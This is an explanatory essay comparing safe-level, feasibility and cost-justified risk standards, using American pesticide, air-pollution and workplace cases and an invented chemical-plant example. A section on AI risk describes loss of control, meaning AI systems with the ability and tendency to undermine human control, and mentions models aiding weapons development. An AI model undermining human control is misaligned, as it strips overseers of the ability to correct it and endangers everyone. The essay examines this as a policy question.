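# Safe, feasible or cost-justified: how far to reduce the risks of hazardous technologies and advanced AI

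## The three standards and how they differ

A risk standard sets how far an activity's risk to people must be reduced. Governments apply such standards to pesticides, factory dust and air pollution, and a few have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). American federal law contains three main kinds. Depending on the statute, a regulator must reduce a risk until the activity is safe, until further reduction would cripple the activity, or until the next precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. The legal scholar Gregory Keating gives the fullest account of this classification in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018). Much of it follows a casebook chapter by Lewis Sargentich, as Keating acknowledges in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* (2003).

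### Why risk reduction has to stop somewhere

Safety engineers usually describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows this convention and distinguishes an activity's inherent risk, before any precautions, from its residual risk, which remains after them. A precaution is any step that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, such as installing a dust filter in a cotton mill or closing the mill.

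Of those two, only closing the mill brings its risk to zero. Most other activities, such as farming, building, driving and flying, also carry a small risk of death that only stopping them would remove. Keating points out that a society which gave up every risky activity would not live long, since people have to eat. Even a very strict rule therefore has to allow some risk. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1980, when it rejected a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe is not the equivalent of risk-free", and observed that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk.

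AI developers face the same decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe enough, recommends eliminating a hazard where possible and otherwise making it less likely or less severe. Regulators, users and developers then have to decide how much of the remaining risk they will tolerate.

### The standards defined

- **The safe-level standard:** Reduce risk until no significant risk of serious harm remains, whatever that costs. A significant risk is one that is large enough, or stands out enough, to call for regulation. Congress applied this standard to pesticide residue on food in 1996. There must be "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all of a person's exposures together, with an extra margin for infants and children.
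- **The feasibility standard:** Reduce significant risk as far as possible without crippling the activity that causes it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, works under this standard. Cost matters, but only because an industry may be unable to bear it. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), Keating describes the aim as practical possibility, as opposed to the greatest net benefit.
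- **The cost-justified standard:** Reduce risk until the next precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. To apply it, a regulator needs a price for the harm. For deaths this is usually the value of a statistical life, the money value given to preventing one expected death, which economists infer from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk.

### A plant with four possible controls

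An invented example shows how much the three standards can differ. A chemical plant exposes 10,000 people equally to its emissions, which cause 10 expected deaths a year. It makes $400m a year in profit before paying for any controls, and it is the only plant in its industry, so the industry survives only if the plant does. Engineers have found four controls that must be installed in order, each building on the last. The regulator values preventing one death at $12m and treats an annual risk of death of one in a million per person as safe.

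| Control added | Extra cost a year | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented | Deaths remaining a year | Annual risk per person | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $400m |
| A | $20m | 6 | $3.3m | 4 | 1 in 2,500 | $380m |
| B | $30m | 2 | $15m | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | $350m |
| C | $40m | 1.9 | $21m | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | $310m |
| D | $400m | 0.09 | $4.4bn | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | a loss of $90m |

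The cost-justified standard requires only control A, which leaves four deaths a year. Control A costs $20m and prevents six deaths, a benefit worth $72m at the regulator's price. Control B would prevent two more, worth $24m, but it costs $30m, and an economist would say the money does more good elsewhere.

Under the feasibility standard, the regulator also requires controls B and C. Neither passes the cost-benefit test, but the plant can pay for both and still earn $310m a year. Control D would turn that profit into a loss of $90m, so the regulator stops at C. One death is still expected every ten years. The risk to each person remains ten times the safe level, which the regulator tolerates because reducing it further would mean closing the plant.

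The safe-level standard requires D. The owners cannot pay for it, and under this standard that is no defence, so the plant closes. If some benefactor did pay for D, the plant could reopen with one expected death a century, which is very low but still not zero. (American law can be stricter than this. In 1990 Congress set a one-in-a-million target for the cancer risk that certain air pollutants add over a whole lifetime, where the plant's limit applies to each single year.)

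Each stopping point depends on a different number. B would become cost-justified if the regulator valued a life at $16m, C at $22m, and D only at more than $4.4 billion. If the plant earned only $80m a year, the feasibility standard would require nothing beyond B, because C would make the plant lose money. Neither change would affect the safe level, which depends on where the regulator draws the line between significant and insignificant risk. If that line were 1 in 100,000, the plant would meet it after C and stay open.

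### The usual order, and an exception

In the example, the safe-level standard is the strictest, followed by the feasibility standard and then the cost-justified standard. Keating regards this as the normal order, and in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* calls feasible precaution "generally more stringent" than cost-justified precaution. But in a footnote to the longer 2018 article, Keating concedes that the order can arguably fail when an activity was not worth starting.

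Suppose the plant earns only $30m a year before controls, and this profit is its only benefit to anyone. It can afford A, which leaves $10m, but not B. The feasibility standard therefore lets it run with four deaths a year. A cost-benefit analyst would value those deaths at $48m, more than the remaining $10m, and conclude that the plant should close. Here cost-benefit analysis, the supposedly lenient standard, protects people better. Keating's own example is free solo climbing, or climbing without a rope. Some people think it foolish to do at all, yet nobody could make its risks insignificant without destroying what climbers value in it. Keating adds that none of the regulated activities in the article fit this pattern.

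Keating uses cases outside regulation to show that the standards also lead to different results in real disputes. In one, a hospital technologist named Green wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves a shift and developed a severe allergy and then asthma. According to evidence at the trial, 5 to 17 percent of American health workers had the allergy. Doctors had not known of the danger when Green became allergic, so a test that weighed the maker's costs against the benefits would probably have excused the maker. A Wisconsin court found the gloves defective anyway, because people who wear protective gloves reasonably expect that normal use will not make them ill. Keating interprets the court's test as a safe-level standard.

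Rescues illustrate feasibility, since people who dig for trapped miners stop when success is no longer possible and seldom work out whether the effort is worth the money. For cost-justified precaution, Keating uses an old case in which a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court ruled that the crew could stay tied up but that the shipowner had to pay for the damage. The losses on both sides could be measured in money and repaired with it afterwards. Keating admits that the comparisons are loose, because courts in such cases usually act after the harm and regulators act before it. Still, they suggest that the choice of standard depends partly on whether the harm can be repaired.

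### Where the standards came from

The safe-level and feasibility standards date from the American reform statutes of the 1960s and 1970s, when the Environmental Protection Agency (1970) and OSHA (1971) began work. Keating cites a count in which only two of ten major environmental statutes from the 1960s to the 1980s expressly let the agency balance benefits against costs in its core decisions. Early in the 1980s the political right took up cost-benefit analysis as an alternative, and in 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to carry it out for significant regulations unless a statute forbade it. Congress still used the older approach as late as 1996, when it chose a safe level for pesticide residue, and supporters of the two approaches have been at odds ever since. Keating recounts this dispute but also takes a side in it. According to a summary by USC Gould, the law school where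 he teaches, his later book *Reasonableness and Risk* still defends "safe" and "feasible" precaution against the economists' view that anything beyond the efficient level is waste.

### Catastrophic risks from AI

Congress wrote these statutes with toxins, carcinogens and dangerous workplaces in mind. The most serious risks from advanced AI are different. One is that somebody could use an AI model to help make a biological or chemical weapon capable of causing mass casualties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is uncertain how much this raises the real danger, since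 an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

Another is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so. Some experts think this is implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time were not capable enough to cause it. In September 2026, however, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

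In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophic outcome did not have to involve mass death, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion also counted.

These risks differ from the plant's in ways that matter for all three standards. Keating describes the harms behind the older statutes as severe, irreparable, avoidable if society gives up the activity, and statistically certain. Cotton mills and refineries run for so long and on such a scale that some workers will fall ill, though no one knows how many or which ones. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, may never happen. Because it would be unprecedented, a regulator has no yearly toll to start from and must rely on laboratory tests, models and expert judgment.

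*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example of such a model, treating irreversible loss of control as a hazard that builds up over time. At a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard over twelve months is 0.12, and the probability of losing control in that time is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a probability of 75 percent over a period of very fast AI progress, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The arithmetic is sound, but there is no record of past catastrophes against which to check the monthly rate.

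An AI catastrophe can also be irreversible for society as a whole, unlike a factory disease. Brown lung disease, which comes from breathing cotton dust, is permanent for the worker who has it, but other people can still count the cases and tighten the limit on dust. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be nobody able to correct the mistake.

The number of people exposed also matters. The plant endangers 10,000 people. If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person would face the same annual risk as the plant's neighbours do after control D, the level that the regulator in the example calls safe. But the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year, compared with 0.01 at the plant, and the deaths would happen all at once or not at all.

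## The case for a safe level

The safe-level standard requires regulators to ignore cost. That makes it the hardest of the three standards to defend, and many economists consider it irrational. American law nevertheless applies it to parts of the food, air and water supply, which nobody can avoid using.

### How the standard works in law

Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, regulators set a maximum residue for each pesticide on raw and processed food. The Act requires a "reasonable certainty" of no harm and an extra margin for children. Regulators do not consider at any step what the limit will cost farmers. Keating interprets this as Congress requiring them to ignore cost, not merely allowing them to.

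The Clean Air Act regulates hazardous air pollutants in two stages. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first requires the largest cut in emissions that plants can achieve, taking cost into account. Six years later, it reviews the remaining cancer risk. If the most exposed person still faces an added lifetime risk of one in a million or more, the agency must issue further rules that provide "an ample margin of safety to protect public health". The focus on the most exposed person matters because an average across a city could hide a serious danger to a family living next to the plant. Some proposed limits on AI risk are also numerical.

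A numerical limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. In Hercules v. EPA, a case about toxic discharges into water, nobody could say how likely the harm was. In 1972 Congress had authorised the EPA to limit such discharges without regard to feasibility or cost. According to Keating, the court ruled that the limits had to "protect against incompletely understood dangers" as well as familiar ones, which made ignorance about a danger a reason for a wider margin of safety.

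The main ruling on cost is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), which concerned the national limits on common air pollutants. The EPA must make each limit strict enough to protect people's health, with some margin for error. Companies and several states challenged new limits on ozone and fine particles, arguing that a very strict limit could itself damage health by closing industries and impoverishing the people who depend on them.

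Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, agreed that this could happen, but said Congress had known it and had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, for instance by letting the EPA waive deadlines for some plants whose operation was essential to public health. Congress had also expressly mentioned cost in many other provisions, so the Court would not treat it as implied in this one. States can consider cost later, when they decide which polluters must cut their emissions and how.

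Justice Stephen Breyer added the practical reason that Congress wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology, and the price of technology that does not exist yet is hard to estimate. In 1970 a senator warned that a 90 percent cut in car emissions could destroy the car industry. Carmakers then developed the catalytic converter, which cut emissions greatly without destroying the industry.

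### When a risk counts as significant

None of these rules is meant to eliminate risk entirely, so regulators need a way to tell which risks are significant. The leading case is the Benzene decision of 1980, in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a new limit on benzene in workplaces. The statute in that case set a feasibility standard, but Keating treats significant risk as a requirement of both the safe-level and feasibility standards.

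OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had lowered the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia at high exposures, but the agency had not shown that 10 parts per million was dangerous. It relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens. Unless industry proved that some level was safe, the agency presumed that none was and set the lowest limit that industry could manage. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, rejected this policy and held that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk at the existing limit. Workplaces contained thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and Stevens thought the policy would let the agency impose enormous costs for little discernible benefit.

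Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour to be significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to choose a point in between. He wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and that OSHA could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

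Industry witnesses in the case estimated that, on the most cautious assumptions, existing exposures would kill at most two out of 30,000 workers every six years. That is about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half the risk in Stevens's second example. The Court did not decide whether such a risk was significant, because OSHA had never made a finding on it.

In Keating's view, a risk's significance depends on more than its probability. The risk must also threaten grave harm and stand out among the other risks of the activity. In Keating's example, a motorcycle's fuel tank has less protection in a crash than a car's, and the rider sits closer to it, so the danger of an explosion is probably greater. Yet Keating considers the risk more significant in a small family car. Motorcyclists already run high risks of head injuries and crushed limbs, and they have given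 up the shelter of a car for the thrill of the ride. Parents who buy a cheap family car want to keep their children reasonably safe, and for them a fire that could kill or disfigure stands out. Breyer made a similar point in Whitman when he said that people call football equipment safe at a level of risk they would never accept in drinking water.

The comparison is persuasive partly because motorcyclists choose their risks. It would be much less persuasive for a factory with a dozen serious hazards, because having many hazards is no reason to care less about each one.

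### The latex gloves

The result of Green v. Smith & Nephew, the latex glove case, depended on which of two tests the court used to decide whether the gloves' design was defective. Legal economists usually regard one, the risk-utility test, as a form of cost-benefit analysis. That test would probably have favoured the maker, because discovering the allergy before many people wore the gloves would have been very expensive and perhaps impossible.

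The Wisconsin court instead used the consumer-expectation test, which asked whether the gloves were more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Keating compares the gloves to clothes. People expect ordinary clothes not to make them seriously ill, and they don't ask whether that safety was worth the money. Rare reactions to a fabric would not violate this expectation, but latex had made a substantial share of health workers allergic.

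Green's case is weaker evidence about precautions. The maker did not know about the allergy, so no rule could have led it to make a safer glove at the time. The choice of test decided who paid for Green's injury. A regulator setting a limit in advance would also have needed to know about the danger.

### Why avoiding harm comes first

Keating argues on moral grounds that a society concerned with people's ability to lead their own lives should put avoiding serious harm ahead of providing benefits. Blindness, chronic pain and lung disease take away abilities that people need whatever they want to do with their lives, and death takes away all of them. The value of a benefit depends much more on the person. In Keating's example, extraordinary hand-eye coordination is indispensable to a top tennis player but of little use to a law professor.

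Harm in this sense is much narrower than cost. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop bears a cost, but the rival has done nothing wrong. It would be wrong for the rival to break the shopkeeper's finger, even though most shopkeepers would prefer a broken finger to bankruptcy. Keating finds the same asymmetry throughout American law. People must not carelessly injure strangers but generally have no duty to rescue them, and sellers must not lie to customers but have no general duty to volunteer useful information. This is puzzling to an economist who counts a dollar of harm and a dollar of benefit as equal and opposite.

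Keating admits that the legal examples are messy. The rescue example, for instance, also involves the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it, so the asymmetry between harm and benefit may be only part of the explanation.

For Keating, avoiding harm takes priority unless people would have to give up something of comparable importance. Pesticides let farmers harvest more from each acre. In a rich country the larger harvest means extra wealth, which nobody needs to lead a decent life, so Congress could reasonably rule out considering cost for all pesticides at once. In a poor country the larger harvest might prevent malnutrition, which impairs people as disease does, and Keating accepts that more pesticide risk could then be justified. The test compares what individuals stand to lose and does not add up small gains across a population.

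This argument depends on who bears the cost. If a strict limit only makes food slightly more expensive, the comparison favours safety. If it closes an industry, the workers lose their livelihoods, which Keating also counts among the things people need to lead their lives. For such industries, Keating supports the feasibility standard instead.

The comparable-importance test also explains why the safe-level standard allows insignificant risks. People need freedom to act as well as protection from injury, and ending all activity to remove the last small risks would damage their lives more than the risks themselves would.

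That is a good reason not to eliminate all risk, but a weaker reason to ignore a small risk that somebody could remove cheaply. Suppose the chemical plant described earlier has installed control D and now causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. At $12m a life, preventing them would be worth $120,000 a year. If engineers then found a fifth control that removed the remaining risk for $50,000 a year, a cost-benefit analyst would require it. A regulator applying the safe-level standard would not, because the risk is already insignificant.

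### Whether the threshold is arbitrary

Livermore and Revesz (2014), in *Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards*, argue that a regulator who may consider only health has no coherent reason to stop anywhere above zero. They call this the stopping-point problem. One of their examples is the EPA's 1978 limit on lead in air, which the agency calculated in four steps:

1. It chose to protect children aged one to five, and treated 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the level at which harm began.
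2. To keep 99.5 percent of these children below 30, it needed an average of 15.
3. It attributed 12 of the 15 to sources other than air, such as paint chips, which left 3 for air.
4. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added about 2 micrograms per decilitre of blood, so it divided 3 by 2 and set the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

The agency could have chosen differently at every step. Some studies put the lead from other sources at 14.4, which would have left 0.6 for air and made the limit five times stricter, at 0.3. By choosing 99.5 percent, the agency also left an estimated 20,605 children in central urban areas above the danger level. If health was the only consideration, it is hard to see why the agency did not choose 99.9 percent.

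Ozone is a harder case, because scientists have not found a level at which its harm clearly stops. *Science and Policy in Setting National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (McGarity, 2015) describes how two heads of the EPA reached different conclusions from the same evidence. Stephen Johnson set the limit at 0.075 parts per million in 2008. Lisa Jackson later prepared a limit of 0.065, which President Obama ordered the agency to withdraw. EPA staff had estimated that, in a bad ozone year, a limit of 0.074 would leave 340,000 children with reduced lung function, compared with 180,000 at 0.064. Johnson gave the estimates for low concentrations little weight because the evidence was uncertain. Jackson gave them more weight, partly because they left out many other health effects.

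McGarity replies that the EPA does have a principle for deciding where to stop, which is to weigh the threatened harm against the uncertainty about whether it will occur. At lower concentrations the evidence gets weaker, until a stricter limit might not protect anyone. This seems reasonable, and the courts have accepted it. But Johnson and Jackson both weighed harm against uncertainty and disagreed, so the answer depends partly on how cautious the decision-maker is. McGarity also recognises that the method would matter less if scientists became confident that ozone was harmful at every level. The agency might then have to decide which risks are trivial.

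Keating defends one in a million as a threshold for this purpose. People already face an annual risk of about 1 in 9,160 of dying in a car accident and about 1 in 540 of dying from cancer. A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread over 70 years, is only about 1 in 70 million a year. Keating concedes that the exact figure is arbitrary but considers the order of magnitude sensible.

That works for one person's risk, but the number of people exposed matters too. If everyone in the United States faced a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, more than 300 people would die of it each year. McGarity doubts that an agency could call that many deaths trivial. He finds it easier to call coughs and wheezes trivial, even when they are common, because they are temporary.

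### Whether regulators secretly consider cost

Livermore and Revesz suspect that regulators solve the stopping-point problem by considering cost without admitting it. When the EPA set the 1978 lead limit, it rejected a high estimate of the lead from other sources because it would produce an "exceptionally stringent standard". Presumably the agency objected to such a standard only because it would be expensive. If cost did influence the decision, the agency hid one of its reasons from the public and the courts.

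In *Rethinking Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Guzy (2016) disputes the claim that regulators secretly weigh costs when they set health-based limits, and argues that these limits have worked well. In *Whitman*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that proof of a regulator secretly weighing costs would be grounds for striking down the limit, but not for changing the law. That is legally correct, but such proof would be hard to find.

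McGarity concedes that the EPA will never adopt an air quality limit that would bring an important industry to the brink of ruin. He still opposes making ruinous cost an official test, because companies and politicians would press the agency to find ruinous costs everywhere. He would allow cost a smaller, indirect role in deciding which risks are trivial. For example, people accept the risk of catching a cold from a handshake partly because refusing to shake hands is awkward.

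The objection is therefore probably right about extreme cases, but Keating's comparable-importance test already gives a reason to hesitate before destroying a major industry. The test excludes the ordinary costs of compliance, and the evidence that those costs secretly determine the limits is much weaker.

### Whether the limits are too lax

Livermore and Revesz found that the safe-level standard can be too lax, although its critics usually complain that it is too strict. The EPA prepares cost-benefit analyses of its air quality limits but is not allowed to use them to set the limits. For most of the recent limits that Livermore and Revesz examined, these analyses supported a stricter limit than the one the agency had chosen, a result they call the inadequacy paradox. Katzen (2016), in *What Appears Obvious Is Not Necessarily So*, found their evidence convincing.

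The figures for the 2008 lead limit show that the result can depend on the assumptions. Most of the difference comes from the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces a benefit's value for each year people must wait for it. Here the rate mainly affects the value of preventing losses in children's IQ. The table shows the middle of the EPA's estimates.

| Limit on lead in air (micrograms per cubic metre) | Yearly net benefit at a 3% discount rate | Yearly net benefit at a 7% discount rate |
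|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $2,660m | $540m |
| 0.15 (chosen) | $3,825m | –$60m |
| 0.10 | $4,855m | –$205m |

The strictest limit is best at a 3 percent discount rate, and the laxest is best at 7 percent. The stricter limit comes out ahead overall only if one averages the two results. Ozone was at first an exception to the pattern, since the EPA's figures suggested the 2008 limit was too strict. By 2015 the agency had lowered its cost estimates. It chose a limit of 70 parts per billion, with a net benefit of about $3 billion outside California, although a limit of 65 would have produced about $6.5 billion.

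Part of the explanation is that the EPA considers each pollutant separately when it sets a limit. Controls on ozone also reduce fine particles, and the agency estimated that this reduction would account for about two-thirds or more of the health benefits of the 2015 ozone rule. A defender of the safe-level standard can reply that a regulator could count these health benefits without considering cost. But that would not solve the problem of the plant's fifth control, where the only reason to act is that the precaution is cheap.

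Livermore and Revesz propose that the EPA work out both limits and adopt the stricter one. Keating's moral argument gives no reason to object, since it concerns protecting people from significant risks, and cheap protection beyond that point wrongs nobody. The legal obstacles are greater. Livermore and Revesz argue that Whitman does not rule out their proposal, because everyone in that case assumed that considering cost would weaken the limits. But the Court also said that a limit must be no stricter than necessary to protect health with an adequate margin of safety, and a limit made stricter because the extra protection is cheap may fail that test. Their proposal also relied on courts deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

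## The case for feasible risk reduction

Keating prefers the feasibility standard where reducing risk to a safe level would close an industry. In American law, the standard applies mainly to workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to limit toxic substances so that no employee suffers "material impairment of health" over a working life, but only "to the extent feasible". According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a Harvard Law Review note, Congress added that phrase after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original text could close every business in the country.

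### How OSHA sets a limit

OSHA usually sets the highest concentration of a substance that workers may breathe, averaged over an eight-hour day. It does so in three steps:

1. It shows that workers face a significant risk at the current limit, as the Benzene decision requires.
2. It finds the lowest concentration that employers could achieve if they tried as hard as technology allows.
3. It asks whether the industry could pay for this and survive. If not, it looks for a higher concentration that the industry can afford.

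OSHA often calculates whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs, but it does not use the answer to set the exposure limit. In American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan (1981), cotton companies argued that it should. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

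### Forcing new technology

The second step can demand more than any company has yet achieved. In 1978 a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's limit on emissions from coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. Even the cleanest and most modern set of ovens met the limit only a third of the time. As Keating explains, the plant with those ovens had not installed every suitable control, and another plant had made dramatic progress after adding new ones. The court asked what the industry could achieve if it did its best, and let OSHA rely on technology that was still experimental.

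Judge J. Skelly Wright stated the rule more generally in United Steelworkers v. Marshall (1980). OSHA may set a limit that no plant has met, as long as it allows reasonable time and has substantial evidence that companies acting "vigorously and in good faith" can develop what they need. OSHA only has to show that engineers have at least conceived of methods that would probably meet the limit and that the industry could generally adopt, and it does not have to prove which device will work.

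Lawyers call such rules technology-forcing. Without them, a company would have little reason to develop a cleaner process, because not having one would excuse it from a stricter limit.

### What an industry can bear

Wright also explained that, under the third step, a limit is economically feasible if the industry as a whole will survive and remain competitive. Some companies may close, particularly those that have lagged behind their rivals in protecting workers.

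As a rough first screen, OSHA generally presumes that an industry can afford a limit if compliance would cost less than 1 percent of its revenue and less than 10 percent of its profits. Businesses routinely absorb changes of this size when fuel prices or rents rise, and most can raise their own prices a little. If the costs are higher, OSHA may still impose the limit, but it first looks more closely at how customers would react to a price increase and how much the industry's costs have varied in the past.

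The chemical plant described earlier earns a profit of $400m a year before controls. Control A would cost 5 percent of that profit, which is within the screen for profits. Controls A and B together would cost 12.5 percent, which exceeds the screen, so OSHA would have to examine the plant's finances before requiring both.

### Cotton dust

The American Textile case concerned byssinosis, or brown lung disease. By one estimate, 100,000 current and former cotton workers had it. About 35,000 of them, or one in twelve workers in the industry, had the most severe grade.

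OSHA set its main limit at 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air. It knew that some workers would still fall ill at that level, but it rejected a limit of 100 because the industry did not have the technology to meet it. For weaving and slashing (coating yarn with starch before weaving), it allowed 750, because mills could not have met a lower limit even with massive spending.

OSHA expected some marginal mills to close rather than comply, but it concluded that the industry would remain profitable and competitive in the long run. The Supreme Court accepted that conclusion.

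### Hexavalent chromium

Hexavalent chromium causes lung cancer. About 558,000 American workers were exposed to it in 2006, many of them in welding, electroplating and pigment production. The exposure limit, set in 1971, was 52 micrograms per cubic metre. OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at that level would kill between 101 and 351 of every 1,000 workers.

The table shows OSHA's estimates for five stricter limits, compiled from the agency's report by Waisman in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (2016). The net benefits are in 2003 dollars and use the midpoint of OSHA's range for each limit.

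| Limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years | Yearly cost | Yearly net benefit at a 3% discount rate | Yearly net benefit at a 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41–164 | $109m–$112m | $56m | –$24m |
| 10 | 21–86 | $165m–$170m | $165m | $6m |
| 5 (chosen) | 10–45 | $273m–$282m | $231m | –$12m |
| 1 | 2.1–9.1 | $552m–$570m | $221m | –$156m |
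| 0.5 | 1.1–4.6 | $996m–$1,033m | –$160m | –$584m |

OSHA first proposed a limit of 1. Meeting it would have cost electroplaters, who coat objects with a thin layer of metal, 2.7 percent of their revenue. That was 65 percent of their profits, because they kept only about four cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. To stay profitable, they would have had to raise prices almost three times as fast as usual, and OSHA doubted that the older and less profitable firms could do so. It feared damage to the industry's competitive structure, though it did not expect electroplating to disappear. It also found that welders could not meet the limit without widespread use of respirators.

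OSHA therefore chose 5, acknowledging that the residual risk was "clearly significant". That risk, 10 to 45 deaths per 1,000 workers, is at least ten times the one-in-a-thousand chance that Justice Stevens had used as an example of a significant risk.

### Why the survival of an industry matters

Driesen (2005), in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, justifies the feasibility standard by how harms and costs fall on individuals. Pollution severely harms a few people, while companies usually spread the cost of controls thinly over many customers. Driesen argues that such small costs cannot justify letting people die or fall seriously ill. The argument changes when a rule would close plants across an industry, because the cost then also falls heavily on a few people.

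In a later article, *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), Driesen imagines a rule that would prevent one death from cancer at a cost of $10m. If the regulated industry sells a million televisions a year, each buyer pays $10 more and hardly notices. If the same $10m closes much of the industry, 10,000 people lose their jobs. A cost-benefit analyst who compares only the totals would treat the two cases alike.

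Driesen argues that people who lose their jobs lose wages, colleagues, part of their identity and a sense of control over their lives. Studies have found that they remain less happy even after they find new work. Driesen claims only that the feasibility standard is one reasonable choice, and accepts that somebody who put saving lives first and closed the television industry would also be acting rationally.

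Keating adds that the workers a workplace rule protects are also the ones who would lose their jobs if the rule closed their industry. He thinks closing a major industry would usually hurt them more than its remaining risks do. He admits that this depends on how easily they could find other work, which OSHA does not investigate.

Keating therefore also argues that if the government closed cotton mills because their risks were significant, fairness would require it to close every similar industry, and nobody could live decently if they all closed. This is a good reason not to close every dangerous industry, but a weaker reason to keep a particular one open, because a government could fairly treat an industry differently if its product had a safe substitute.

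Keating also uses the comparison with mine rescues. While miners were still alive underground, most people would find it indecent to calculate whether the rescue money could save more lives if spent on mine safety, though an economist might point out that it could. Keating thinks people feel this way out of solidarity, and gives the extreme example of soldiers who risk their lives to recover the bodies of comrades. Even this is admirable only if the soldiers have some chance of succeeding. Keating concedes that it is "romantic" to extend such solidarity to an ordinary workplace.

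The comparison with rescue helps explain why people resist putting a price on a life, but it is less useful for deciding how far to reduce a risk. Unlike rescuers, OSHA may stop short of a physically possible precaution if the industry could not afford it. Rescuers also know whose lives are at stake, while regulators do not.

### Whether the standard demands too much

Masur and Posner (2010) argue in *Against Feasibility Analysis* that the feasibility standard has no moral justification. They also argue that it leads to too much regulation of profitable industries and too little of unprofitable ones, because an industry's ability to pay for a precaution has little to do with whether the precaution is worth its cost. In their view, a rule that barely reduces a risk at great expense to consumers is a mistake even if no plant closes, and a rule that prevents a great deal of harm is worthwhile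 even if many plants close.

One of their two main examples is chromium. At a 7 percent discount rate, the best limit in the table is 10, and OSHA's choice of 5 is $18m a year worse. At 3 percent, 5 is the best limit. These results use the middle estimates, which are very uncertain, since OSHA put the yearly benefit of its limit anywhere between $36m and $896m. With the highest estimates and a 3 percent rate, the best limit would be 1, and OSHA's choice would be too lax. With the lowest estimates and a 7 percent rate, every limit in the table would cost more than it was worth.

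Masur and Posner themselves conclude that the best limit was probably between 1 and 10, a range that includes OSHA's choice. Driesen points out that the feasibility standard gave OSHA a clearer answer here than cost-benefit analysis did. Driesen also objects that Masur and Posner assume the conclusion they are trying to prove, because they define too much and too little regulation by the cost-benefit result.

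Chromium is an easy case for the standard's defenders because the costs and benefits were fairly close. In a harder case, the standard might require a very profitable industry to spend billions to prevent one death. Driesen answers that thinly spread costs "simply deserve no weight" beside concentrated harms, and he presents this as a claim about people's overall well-being. Waisman is unconvinced, because anyone who cares about total well-being has to count a $1 loss to each of 100,000 people. Driesen's argument makes more sense as one about fairness.

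Keating argues from fairness, but Waisman thinks he goes too far. If nothing less than the loss of a major activity is comparable to a significant risk of death, an industry must pay for even the tiniest reduction in that risk, at any price it can survive.

Waisman instead compares what each worker gains with what each customer pays. Suppose 100,000 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year. Employers could remove the risk for $100m a year, adding $20 to each of five million customers' bills. If each worker would pay $600 to be rid of the risk, the total benefit is $60m, and a cost-benefit analyst would reject the rule. Waisman would accept it, because no customer could reasonably refuse to pay $20 to spare a worker a burden worth $600.

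Waisman applies the same reasoning to chromium. Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 cut a worker's yearly risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. OSHA valued a statistical life at $6.8m, which made this reduction worth more than $4,000 to each worker. The extra cost was $112m a year, and Waisman expects that employers passed it on to millions of consumers at less than $100 each.

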